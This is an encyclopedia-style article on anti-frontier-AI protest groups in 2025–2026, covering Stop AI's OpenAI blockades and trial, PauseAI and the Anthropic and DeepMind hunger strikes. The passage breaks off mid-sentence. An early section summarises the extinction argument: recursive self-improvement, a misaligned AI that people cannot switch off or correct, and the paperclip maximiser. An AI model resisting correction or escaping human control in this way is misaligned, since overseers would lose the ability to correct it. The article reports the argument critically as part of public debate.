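# Protest movements against frontier AI in the United States and Europe, 2025–2026

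## Who opposed frontier AI before the protests of 2025, and why

Since early 2025, small groups in the United States and Europe have blockaded and occupied AI companies' offices, gone on hunger strike, boycotted products and marched in cities including San Francisco, Washington, London and Paris. They want to stop or slow frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Many of the protesters believe that the successors of today's models could cause human extinction. Others protest because of jobs, data centres or technology executives' political spending. The groups also disagree about whether to ask for a temporary pause or a ban, and about civil disobedience, which is deliberate, open and non-violent law-breaking by people who accept arrest.

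### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work, though definitions vary. OpenAI defines it as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Stop AI, a civil disobedience group in the San Francisco Bay Area, defines it more strictly in its undated proposal to governments, as a system more intelligent and more productive than any one person in every domain. Superintelligence is a stronger term, which Hardin (2026) defined as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. That definition appears in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned on the risks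 of powerful technologies since 2014.

The choice of term decides how much a ban would forbid. Stop AI says it wants to ban AGI, but its proposal treats any model at or above the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, as general-purpose AI that governments should destroy. The group would first limit the computing used in training to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, roughly what it says GPT-4 took. It would then lower the limit to 10<sup>12</sup>, a figure it defends by comparison with IBM's Watson, the computer that won the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011. The comparison confuses total operations with operations per second. Watson ran at 80 trillion operations per second, so it would reach the lower limit in about an eightieth of a second. That limit would rule out almost every neural network now in use.

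PauseAI, an international group that asks for a temporary halt to training more capable models, has much narrower aims. When Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* appeared in November 2025, PauseAI supporters objected in the comments to the label "anti-AI", and one suggested "anti-AGI" instead.

### The argument that AI could end in extinction

The groups word it differently, but the argument has four steps.

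1. AI companies are trying to build systems more capable than people in every field. PauseAI stresses that one of those fields is the building of more powerful AI.
2. A system that does AI research better than the best human experts can design a better successor, which can design a better one in turn. Stop AI calls this recursive self-improvement and regards it as the point of no return between AGI and superintelligence.
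3. Nobody has a reliable way to make such a system's goals match human interests, a task that researchers call alignment. Morgan (2026) illustrates the danger with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a powerful AI that has instructions to make as many paperclips as possible and eliminates people in the process. The system needs no malice.
4. People could not switch off or correct a system far more capable than themselves. If its goals conflicted with theirs, they would lose control permanently, and might all die.

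Protesters can cite the companies' own statements to support the first and third steps. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a 2023 statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a blog post quoted by Axios in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He was conceding a problem with the current state of the work, which leaves open whether more time would solve it. The second and fourth steps are predictions, and experts disagree widely about how likely they are.

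Stop AI goes further than most and holds that nobody can ever solve the problem. An organiser explained this view in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, a forum post from October 2024. The organiser argued that machines and human bodies need different physical conditions, and that the machine components that best maintain and copy themselves will persist. Over time, these components would change the environment to suit hardware, which would kill people whatever goals the designers had chosen. The organiser put the long-run risk of extinction above 99%.

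That figure is high largely because it applies "over a long enough period". Any constant yearly risk eventually adds up to near certainty. At 1% a year, the total passes 99% after about 460 years, so the figure is a poor guide to the risk in the coming decades. A reader replied under the post that only a fringe minority of experts believed the figure, even among those who worry about AI. The organiser also acknowledged weaknesses in the group's press release and thought the idea of AGI within a year made no sense. The same post makes a more modest argument, which does not depend on the 99% figure, that nobody should build the system unless someone can show that the risk is below some tolerably small threshold.

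### Jobs, weapons, water, art and political money

Many people join these protests for reasons that don't depend on a view about superintelligence. Stop AI's proposal lists many of them. It says that AI companies admit AGI will take most jobs, and it would let the members of a profession vote to ban an AI tool that threatens their work. It would ban the use of AI in mass surveillance and censorship. It would also ban all AI-generated images, video, audio and text, partly on the ground that companies train their models on the work of writers, actors and artists without permission.

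Similar complaints came up at a London march in February 2026. In Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, three picture-book authors and illustrators said that AI was scraping their community's work and replacing them. Other marchers often brought up data centres and their water use. Military use was an older grievance. In February 2024, PauseAI members gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters partly because the company had changed its policy against military uses of its models.

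Several of these complaints involve corporate power, which is the main complaint for some protesters. Wynd Kaufmyn, a Stop AI organiser, told Morgan that the AI problem exists because "we have corporations running the world". TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports that activists started QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott OpenAI's ChatGPT, after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Donald Trump. The activists also object that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement screens résumés with an OpenAI model. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* reported that the campaign's complaint had widened to OpenAI's power and influence in general by the time the company was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public.

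These grievances do not all lead to the same remedy. A customer who leaves ChatGPT for Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude punishes OpenAI for its politics but gives business to another frontier developer, so the boycott by itself does little to reduce the risk of extinction. PauseAI UK describes the people who work on AI's present harms ("AI ethics") and those who work on catastrophic risk ("AI safety") as historically opposed. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the British group Pull the Plug, told Transformer that nobody has to choose between the two. Stop AI moved towards the same view in late 2025 under a new leader, Matthew Hall, who thought that people shut down when a message frightens them too much. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, prefers to organise around the single demand for a pause, because he thinks a movement needs something simple to unite around and that political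 actors find it harder to capture a group with a precise request.

### From an open letter to a split over breaking the law

According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, the people most worried about extinction from AI spent years trying to change things from jobs in AI labs, government and think tanks rather than by protesting. This approach is known as the "inside game".

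The first large public appeal was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, about a week after the release of GPT-4. It asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and recommended independent audits and the tracking of large stocks of computing power. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher on AI ethics, argued that the letter played up a science-fiction future at the expense of present problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite pause. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) noted that Silicon Valley had not heeded the letter.

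PauseAI took its name from the letter. Joep Meindertsma, who ran a Dutch software firm, put his job on hold and founded the group in Utrecht in May 2023. The Future of Life Institute is now its largest single funder, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). The group's official history, *About Us*, gives its first public action as a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels on 23 May 2023, which demanded a summit to pause AI development. But an older list on the group's website includes protests at Google DeepMind in London from 19 May and at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May.

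Protests followed in several countries on 21 October 2023, and on 1 November PauseAI demonstrated at Bletchley Park in England, where the British government was hosting the first international AI Safety Summit. Campaign for AI Safety (2023), a separate group, advertised the Bletchley protest and called for a pause on billboards in London. The governments at Bletchley signed a declaration acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Meindertsma considered it a small first step and asked for binding treaties, with the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals as one of his models. On 13 May 2024, before the next summit in Seoul, PauseAI coordinated protests across thirteen countries. Meindertsma has since said that protests were only a small part of the work, and that volunteers achieved more by writing to politicians and meeting with them.

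Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through PauseAI and wanted to use civil disobedience, but PauseAI requires its volunteers to obey the law. Reichstadter had spent 28 hours on top of a Washington bridge in 2022 to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, told Goldman, "I kicked them out." Morgan describes the break more gently, as two people who found a common idea and formed a group around it. Both accounts attribute the break to the pair's interest in civil disobedience. Reichstadter and Kirchner founded Stop AI in 2024.

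To argue that law-breaking would work, the new group, Stop AI, cites research in its proposal on non-violent campaigns against governments. The research found that such campaigns very often succeeded once 3.5% of a population took an active part, which would be about 12 million people in the United States. It concerned the overthrow of tyrannical governments, and Stop AI concedes that it uses the figure only to show the power of peaceful protest. The proposal also claims that a small group could stop AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. One organiser's *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* makes the more modest claim that a blockade might make the group "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and draw public attention. Stop AI planned its first sit-in at OpenAI's gate for 21 October 2024 and announced beforehand that its members would be arrested.

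Elmore objects for reputational as well as legal reasons. She told Goldman that PauseAI vets its volunteers and tightly controls its message so that nobody associates it with extreme views. PauseAI US says it has not worked with Stop AI since the split.

### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. (The press release is now dated March 2026, but Semafor reported the launch on the day it happened.) The statement asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which would end only once scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supported building it.

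This differs from the 2023 letter, which asked for a pause of a fixed period and covered models that labs could already train. It also differs from the position of Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban and says nobody could ever meet the first condition. The text doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or how much public support would be enough. Stuart Russell, who signed, said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures.

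The text was short enough that people with little else in common could easily sign it. Signatories from the American right included Steve Bannon, a former aide to Trump, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed, as did the former Irish president Mary Robinson and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama. Hardin also lists evangelical leaders, a papal adviser on AI, Prince Harry and five Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* put the total above 50,000 soon after the launch and called it the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The institute's counter has since reached 71,390, including 5,000 signatures from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. However, signing took little effort and did not commit anyone to march.

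### The main groups

Three newer campaigns appeared within months of the statement. Lurken, who had co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug with Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, at the end of 2025. QuitGPT started in early February 2026 (Geo News, 2026). In March, *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* (Trazzi, 2026) announced the first march of Stop the AI Race, after Anthropic had dropped a commitment to pause development. Trazzi's campaign wants every major lab's chief executive to promise a pause if all the other major labs credibly do the same. The novelist Robin Sloan, who joined one of the campaign's marches in San Francisco, admired this demand because companies could conceivably meet it.

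The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a much older research organisation. Its researchers now argue for a global treaty to halt work towards superintelligence. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares such a treaty with past arms control agreements. ControlAI, a British group that often appears in the same news reports, lobbies legislators but does not organise demonstrations.

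| Group | Founded | Base | Main demand | Breaks the law on purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop AI | 2024 | San Francisco Bay Area | Permanent ban on AGI | Yes, by non-violent civil disobedience |
| PauseAI | May 2023 | Began in Utrecht; national branches | Binding international treaty to pause frontier AI | No; its code of conduct forbids it |
| Stop the AI Race | March 2026 (first march) | San Francisco | Promise by each major lab to pause if the others do | No |
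| QuitGPT | February 2026 | United States, mostly online | Stop using and paying for ChatGPT | Unclear; the boycott itself is lawful |
| Pull the Plug | End of 2025 | United Kingdom | Legally binding citizens' assemblies on AI | Unclear; it has marched with PauseAI |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 2000 | Berkeley, California | Global treaty to halt work towards superintelligence | No |

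## Stop AI's blockades of OpenAI and the San Francisco trial

Stop AI is a very small group. Most of its members once lived together in a house in West Oakland, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. From October 2024 they tried to close OpenAI's offices by sitting in front of the doors, and they expected to explain themselves to a jury afterwards. Wynd Kaufmyn, who taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years, was the first of them to stand trial in the city, and the jury convicted her in June 2026.

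### What Stop AI asks of governments

The group's proposal to governments is undated but must be later than December 2024, because Stop AI cites results from OpenAI's o3 model. Under the proposal, governments would ban AGI, destroy existing general-purpose models, and disband any company that builds only such systems. A larger company would have to disband the division responsible. Officials would track computer hardware as they track supplies for nuclear weapons, and would cut off any company that tried again.

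Stop AI also wants a new US federal agency to protect people from AI. Its staff could not profit from AI, and they would need enough expertise to judge a new system without a company's help. They would also have to believe that nobody can ever control an AGI. Stop AI considers this belief the most important qualification because it thinks officials without it would not go through with a permanent ban. The rule would exclude most AI safety researchers, since they are looking for a way to control AGI. Transformer describes Stop AI's approach to the rest of that field as extremely adversarial.

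Some of Stop AI's demands would be very hard to enforce. The group wants governments to ban new AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and to destroy all such material that already exists, everywhere. That would require a reliable way to recognise it, yet Stop AI argues in the same passage that people can no longer tell what is real online, and warns readers that they cannot even know whether a person wrote the proposal. The group would also ban the open release of large models and the use of AI in any field where biased training data makes it do more harm than good, such as handling insurance claims.

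Stop AI says the public is already on its side. It cites 2023 AI Policy Institute polls in which 82% of Americans did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves, 72% wanted development to slow down and 63% wanted regulators to actively prevent superintelligence. Stop AI takes this to mean that a majority wants AI development to stop, but wanting it to slow down is not the same as wanting it to stop. In October 2024, one of the group's organisers wrote more cautiously that answering a poll takes little commitment and that most Americans probably did not feel strongly yet.

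### What AI would remain

Stop AI says it does "not necessarily" want to ban all AI, "just whatever is necessary to keep humanity alive." It would allow tools built for a single field, as long as they stay under its limit on training.

A small neural network that reads handwritten digits would fit under the final limit of 10<sup>12</sup> operations. Training one with 60,000 adjustable numbers on 60,000 example images, with ten passes through the images, takes about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations. Training AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that helped to start the current boom in neural networks, took several hundred thousand times the limit. Software that does not use neural networks could stay, and so could a small network, unless most members of a profession voted to keep it out of their work.

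Stop AI acknowledges that people already depend on larger AI systems. It would phase them out slowly at first to avoid infrastructure breakdown, but adds that "infrastructure collapse is better than human extinction" and that a quick phase-out is better than a slow one. It takes this position because it believes the alternative is near-certain death. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% or 10% could want strict limits on frontier AI and still think this is a bad trade-off, since a network that sorts parcels or reads X-rays has no obvious path to superintelligence.

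### How a few people meant to stop an industry

Stop AI gives two accounts of how it would win. In one, a small group's repeated barricades are enough alone. In the other, the barricades spread the word until millions join.

Before the first sit-in, at OpenAI's office at 575 Florida Street, an organiser described the plan. Members would return to the gate after each arrest and release, until a court jailed them to await trial. They would then plead necessity, a defence for people who break the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. Climate activists had tried that defence before, with mixed results. The organiser did not expect the plan to stop AI development by itself, and said writers, workers and other communities with their own complaints would also have to restrict the data, labour and hardware that AI companies need.

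The organiser hoped that an acquittal would leave the group free to keep blocking doors for as long as the companies went on causing harm. But an acquittal would have settled only that case, and prosecutors could have charged the same people again for the next blockade.

Stop AI cites Just Stop Oil, a British climate group that blocked roads and company entrances, as evidence that a small group can win. Stop AI says these tactics forced Parliament to stop issuing new oil and gas licences in 2024, with the support of far less than 1% of the population. But the Labour Party had promised to end new licences before it won the general election of July 2024, and its victory explains the change more directly than the roadblocks do. Just Stop Oil may have helped put the subject on Labour's agenda, but that would be a much smaller effect than Stop AI claims, and one that depended on a large party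 being ready to adopt the demand.

The plan for other countries is vaguer. Stop AI wants to win in the United States first because the leading companies are there. It then wants to help people in China and Russia resist their governments peacefully if those governments will not listen, and says its members should be prepared to die in that effort. It was still looking for contacts in both countries when it wrote the proposal.

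### The 3.5% figure

The idea that 3.5% of a population is enough comes from Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and non-violent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, drive out an occupier or win independence for a territory. About 53% of the non-violent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones, which is why Stop AI calls peaceful protest "nearly twice as effective". Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5% of the population actively took part at its peak.

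Chenoweth has since added several cautions. The figure describes past campaigns, and reaching it does not guarantee that a new one will win. Very few campaigns got that far, and two that did, in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain from 2011, failed. Most successful campaigns won with fewer people. A crowd on one day is only the visible part of a campaign that may have spent years organising and winning over officials, soldiers or businesses. A movement with wide support will also find it easier to fill the streets, so the crowd may be partly a sign of success that was coming for other reasons.

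The biggest difficulty for Stop AI is that Chenoweth counted campaigns to bring down rulers, whereas Stop AI wants an elected government to ban a technology. The ban would also have to last long after the protests ended. Stop AI partly concedes this, but it also argues that the US government is tyrannical because it refuses to protect people from AI, and it still treats 3.5% as a target: "If we get that 3.5% population threshold we can stop AI development."

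Gazetteer SF, a local news site, counted about 20 people at each of two Stop AI gatherings outside San Francisco's City Hall in 2026. To reach its target of 12 million people, or 3.5% of the US population, the group would have to grow 600,000-fold, or double about 19 times. Kaufmyn has said she sees a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. To reach the target within three years, Stop AI would have to double about every two months.

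Nothing of the kind has happened. The group did try to make joining easy. *Overview of Recent International Demonstrations Against AI*, a forum post listing protests and their organisers, reports that the group held weekly meetings in bars on Wednesdays and Sundays.

### The blockades of October 2024 to February 2025

Stop AI began with a sit-in planned for 21 October 2024 and returned to OpenAI repeatedly over the following months. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder, later described the protests from October to February as a single series of non-violent blockades. Prosecutors brought charges over the 2024 protests before the group held its best-known protest.

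On Saturday 22 February 2025, Stop AI members gathered at OpenAI's new headquarters on Third Street. Co-founder Sam Kirchner said through a megaphone that they would lock the doors because a company should not exist if it admits that what it is building could kill everyone. Reichstadter told the crowd that they had a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives. He then locked the front door's handles together with a steel chain, and several people sat down in front.

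OpenAI called 911. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business after Chaining Doors*, police told the protesters that they were on private property and could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused, so officers cited them and cut the chain from the door.

Stop AI had said that at least six people would risk arrest. Police arrested three, according to a San Francisco Chronicle count repeated in Fox LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. California police often arrest people for minor offences and release them with a citation, so the count does not contradict the prosecutors' version. The protesters demanded that OpenAI close and that the government permanently ban AGI. Some also called for further investigation into the death of Suchir Balaji,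 a former OpenAI employee who had accused the company of breaking copyright law. The medical examiner had ruled his death a suicide.

The offices were closed that Saturday, so the blockade may have inconvenienced a few people but cannot have delayed OpenAI's research by much, if at all. It worked as a demonstration, and a reporter and photographer from KQED were there to record it. To test the claim that barricades alone can stop AGI, Stop AI would have needed to close a working office on many weekdays, and probably data centres as well, with enough people to replace those in jail.

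By the summer the group was also holding ordinary protests. In a press release, Stop AI (2025) announced a peaceful two-hour demonstration outside the same building on 25 July and repeated its demand that governments shut down OpenAI and every other project working towards AGI. The release lists a third co-founder, Derek Allen, beside Reichstadter and Kirchner. The group had earlier put the risk of extinction at more than 99%. It now cited a figure of 19%, which it took from a survey of AI researchers, and quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has given several estimates of around 50% for an attempted AI takeover.

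### Altman's subpoena and Reichstadter's return to jail

Kaufmyn, Reichstadter and Kirchner did not deny that they had blocked OpenAI's business. They told KQED they were going to trial to draw attention to their cause. Stop AI said the trial would be the first time a jury of ordinary people had to consider whether AI might cause human extinction.

Their best-known potential witness was Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He once said that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us", and Kaufmyn cited this remark as one of her reasons for blocking the doors. In November 2025 Altman was on stage at the Sydney Goldstein Theater in San Francisco with Steve Kerr, the Warriors' head coach, when a member of the defence team walked up and served him with a subpoena to testify. Transformer reported that the person came from the public defender's office. The delivery made national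 news.

Altman's lawyers asked the court to cancel the subpoena. On 21 November Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to whichever judge would preside over the trial. She also issued a warrant for Kirchner, who had missed the hearing. Around the same time, Kirchner left the group and disappeared.

Another court order, issued after an earlier arrest, had barred Reichstadter from OpenAI's premises. On 3 December he announced on X that he would keep protesting there anyway, and police arrested him outside the headquarters the next day. Jail records KQED checked on 5 December showed he was still in custody without bail. Reichstadter had fasted outside Anthropic's office that September. He had left two teenage children in Miami to join the campaign, and said he was doing it to guarantee them a future.

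He had in effect carried out the October 2024 plan for members to keep returning until a court held them. It was a way to get attention, but it took the group's most prominent member away from organising just before the trial was due. The court moved the trial from 5 December to 29 January 2026, and it began months after that, with only one defendant.

### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Kaufmyn faced four misdemeanour charges over the blockade of 22 February:

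- interfering with a business
- trespassing with intent to interfere with a business
- unlawful assembly
- refusing to disperse at a riot

The word "riot" is misleading here because the California law on refusing to disperse also covers people who stay at an unlawful assembly after a warning, and the prosecutors described people sitting in front of a locked door. The maximum sentence was a year in jail, but Kaufmyn guessed she would get about 30 days.

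On the morning of Kaufmyn's first appearance, about 20 members of Stop AI held a press conference on the steps of City Hall. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that no other news outlet came. Kaufmyn said the court had given her only a few days' notice, and that many people were probably watching online. She added that her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, would argue necessity, and that the trial might last about ten days if the judge allowed it.

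To use this defence in California, the defendant has to show that there was an emergency, that she had no adequate legal alternative and that her act did not create a greater danger than the one she wanted to prevent. She also has to show that a reasonable person in her position would have thought the act necessary, so a sincere fear is not enough. If the evidence is too weak, the judge can refuse to let the jury consider the defence.

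Kaufmyn had a stronger case that AI was dangerous than that her blockade would help. Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of the best-known AI researchers, testified for her. He has argued that companies should have to give rigorous safety guarantees before they develop more capable systems. Jurors could accept this and still doubt that locking a closed office on a Saturday would prevent human extinction. Police had also offered her a legal way to protest a few feet away. Her best reply would be that lawful protest had failed to slow the companies, but that is true of many causes, and courts have generally not let it excuse breaking the law.

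The judge, Michael Begert, probably let the jury consider necessity. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* reported that the jury rejected the argument. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, said the same in remarks published in NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail Tells OpenAI, Anthropic And Meta*. Krueger is sympathetic to Kaufmyn and had spoken at her press conference. Russell's testimony is further evidence, since a professor's views on AI safety have little to do with whether someone refused to leave a doorway. This evidence doesn't establish what Begert told the jurors before they deliberated, and people sometimes say that a jury "rejected" a defence when they only mean that it convicted.

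Altman almost certainly never testified. A judge cancelled his subpoena in December 2025, but Kaufmyn still hoped to issue it again when her trial began. She told Gazetteer SF that Altman's testimony would be "more than appropriate" if the judge allowed the necessity defence. Reports of the trial mention Russell as a witness but not Altman, whose appearance would have been major news.

San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins announced on 9 June 2026 that the jury had found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts. Jenkins said the jury had rejected the idea that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end. Her office's account of the evidence does not describe any specific danger to anyone, though chaining a door can be dangerous if people are inside.

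Mishaan said that Begert dismissed one of the four convictions, for interfering with a business, because it raised issues under the First Amendment, which protects free speech and assembly. The state law on that offence exempts activity that the constitution protects. If Mishaan is right, three convictions remain. News reports in August still listed all four, apparently because they relied on the District Attorney's announcement from before the dismissal.

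Kaufmyn said she was surprised by the verdict after Russell's testimony, and that it "made me disappointed in humans". Stop AI had wanted a jury of ordinary people to hear about the threat of extinction, and the twelve jurors who convicted her apparently did. But they did not have to decide whether AI is dangerous, so the verdict is weak evidence of what they thought of her warning.

### The sentence and the remaining cases

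The court sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven because each day in custody counted as two. She also owed fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. These details come from Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Mishaan planned to challenge the stay-away order at the next court date. She did not announce an appeal against the convictions, and the August news reports do not mention one.

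Kaufmyn, then 69, went to jail on 14 August 2026. Supporters outside the courthouse called for her release while sheriff's deputies handcuffed her. She had been jailed briefly before over protests about nuclear weapons and foreign wars. Krueger said she could become "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". Parks's arrest on a segregated bus in 1955 led to the Montgomery bus boycott, but it mattered so much because local organisers kept tens of thousands of people off the buses for over a year. Stop AI has no comparable ability to mobilise people.

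Kaufmyn may well be the first person sentenced to jail for a protest against AI. Several outlets called her the first person jailed for one, but Reichstadter had been in San Francisco County Jail eight months earlier.

Kaufmyn's seven days in jail drew more attention than the trial had. Only one local outlet attended the press conference at the trial's opening, but the Guardian covered her surrender, and Indian and British outlets picked up the story. Kaufmyn said she was beginning to feel vindicated because prominent people had started to raise similar concerns. More than 1,000 researchers at leading AI companies had signed a letter warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it, and Senator Bernie Sanders had called on the companies to pause. The researchers and Sanders did not need Stop AI to learn of the risk, and there is no sign that the blockades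 influenced them.

The cases against Kaufmyn's two co-defendants appear to be unresolved. In December 2025 both men were still awaiting trial, and the warrant for Kirchner was outstanding. Reichstadter was free again by the time Kaufmyn's trial began, and he spoke at her press conference, at times close to tears. When the court sentenced her, she was the only member of Stop AI to have stood trial in San Francisco.

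### From OpenAI's doors to City Hall

Even before the stay-away order, Kaufmyn and her colleagues had begun to focus on the city's legislators instead of company executives. They had started demonstrating at City Hall, and Kaufmyn said of the officials there, "They're the ones that need to stop those companies." She most hoped to persuade Rafael Mandelman, the president of the Board of Supervisors, whom she knew socially and from his time on the board of City College.

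Stop AI wants a permanent international ban, and politicians are a more sensible target for that than OpenAI's offices, since OpenAI is unlikely to shut itself down. But city supervisors have no power to impose such a ban. At most, they could make it harder for AI companies to operate in San Francisco or support a campaign for national legislation.

A longer list of demands, reported from the San Francisco march of 14 November 2026, covers data centres, automation, schools, military use and biology laboratories run by AI. It is unclear whose list it was. A different group with a similar name, Stop the AI Race, organised the march, so it is easy to credit one group with the other's demands. *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*, an AFP report in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, gives the marchers' demand as a treaty between the United States and China to ban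 superintelligence. The list partly resembles Stop AI's earlier positions. Stop AI's proposal would let workers vote against automation and names data centres as places to blockade, and Kaufmyn and Reichstadter spoke about the use of AI in war before their court hearing in November 2025. The items on schools and biology laboratories have no counterpart in the proposal.

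## The hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted for shorter periods outside Google DeepMind in London. Neither company met the strikers' demands. Trazzi had asked only for one public statement from DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and he later organised marches with the same demand.

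### Thirty days outside Anthropic

On 1 September, Reichstadter put a folding chair and a chalkboard near an entrance to Anthropic's building on Howard Street. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) gives that date and reports that he was taking vitamins and electrolytes but no calories. *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco* (Zhou, 2025) describes him on the ninth day of his strike and includes a photograph dated 10 September, which would fit a start on 2 September. The accounts may differ only in whether they count the first day.

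He was 45 and had run a jewellery business in Florida. In April 2022 he had already spent two weeks on hunger strike outside the offices of the mayor of Miami-Dade County to draw attention to climate change, according to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026).

Morgan reports that Reichstadter had left Stop AI in August 2025 amid internal disputes. If so, he undertook the Anthropic fast on his own, though many people took it for a Stop AI action because he had co-founded the group and was facing trial over its blockades.

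Morgan and Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* both put the fast at 30 days, so it would have ended on 30 September. It isn't clear why he stopped then. Anthropic had conceded nothing, and in his closing message he accused the AI companies of a "malignant conspiracy" that corrupt governments were protecting.

### The fast in London

Trazzi, a 29-year-old filmmaker who had spent three years in AI, mostly on safety research, began his fast outside DeepMind on 5 September. Sheremet travelled from Amsterdam and joined him on the third day. Sheremet had dropped out of a master's degree in AI before finishing his thesis because he had decided the main problem was not technical. He told Waite (2025), in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI 'catastrophe'*, that the problem was companies trying to build human-level AI as fast as possible.

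Trazzi appears to have ended his fast after seven days, around 11 September, when he had nearly fainted and a doctor advised him to eat. Sheremet appears to have fasted for about 16 days, until around 22 September. He had said at the start that he would stay for one to three weeks unless Google acted.

By the fourth day, Trazzi was hungry and got tired walking up stairs, but he told Waite that he felt energised by the support.

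### Two different demands

Reichstadter delivered a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 2 September, according to Zhou. In his public statement, copied in the forum post *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, he called on the company's managers, directors and employees to "immediately stop their reckless actions" and repair the harm already done. He also asked them to do everything they can to end the race towards more powerful general AI, and to make sure the public knows how dangerous it is. In *Defiance AI-o*, Wilkins's interview from the ninth day of the strike, he said he wanted Amodei either to stop or to explain himself face to face.

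Trazzi opened with almost the same words as Reichstadter, speaking of an emergency and of companies racing to build ever more powerful systems, and said he was there to support him (Remmelt, 2025, *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*). But he added a much narrower request. In an open letter quoted by Waite, he asked Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would "halt the development of frontier AI models" if every other big developer, Chinese as well as Western, also stopped.

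Anthropic would have had to give up most of its business to meet Reichstadter's demand. Trazzi's demand was easier to meet, since Hassabis could have agreed to it almost immediately and DeepMind would not have had to change anything until its rivals agreed. Trazzi told Waite that he had looked for something that would make the world better and that Hassabis might agree to within a couple of weeks. Anyone could also check whether Hassabis had done it, whereas Reichstadter's call to do "everything in their power" has no clear point at which a company has done enough.

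Trazzi was less precise with reporters. In Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025), he asked Hassabis to say that DeepMind would not *release* more frontier models if the others also stopped. That is a weaker promise, because a company can keep training more capable models and using them internally without releasing them. The letter, which refers to development, is the better guide to what he wanted.

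### How a hunger strike is meant to work

Hunger strikers bear nearly all the hardship of their protest themselves, whereas a blockade burdens the people it keeps out. Whatever power the tactic has comes from that hardship. Going hungry for weeks is hard to fake and brings no obvious personal gain, so onlookers can infer that the strikers mean what they say. This matters for a movement whose central claim, that AI may soon kill everyone, sounds far-fetched to many people. When someone makes that claim but carries on as usual, it is easy to conclude that he doesn't quite believe it.

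The strikers also challenged Amodei and Hassabis personally. Both had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Sheremet told Waite that if Hassabis said such things, his actions should match. The strikers hoped staff would feel the same pressure each time they walked past.

A comment under the forum post on Reichstadter's fast, probably by Trazzi, gives several reasons for choosing Anthropic over a company with less interest in safety:

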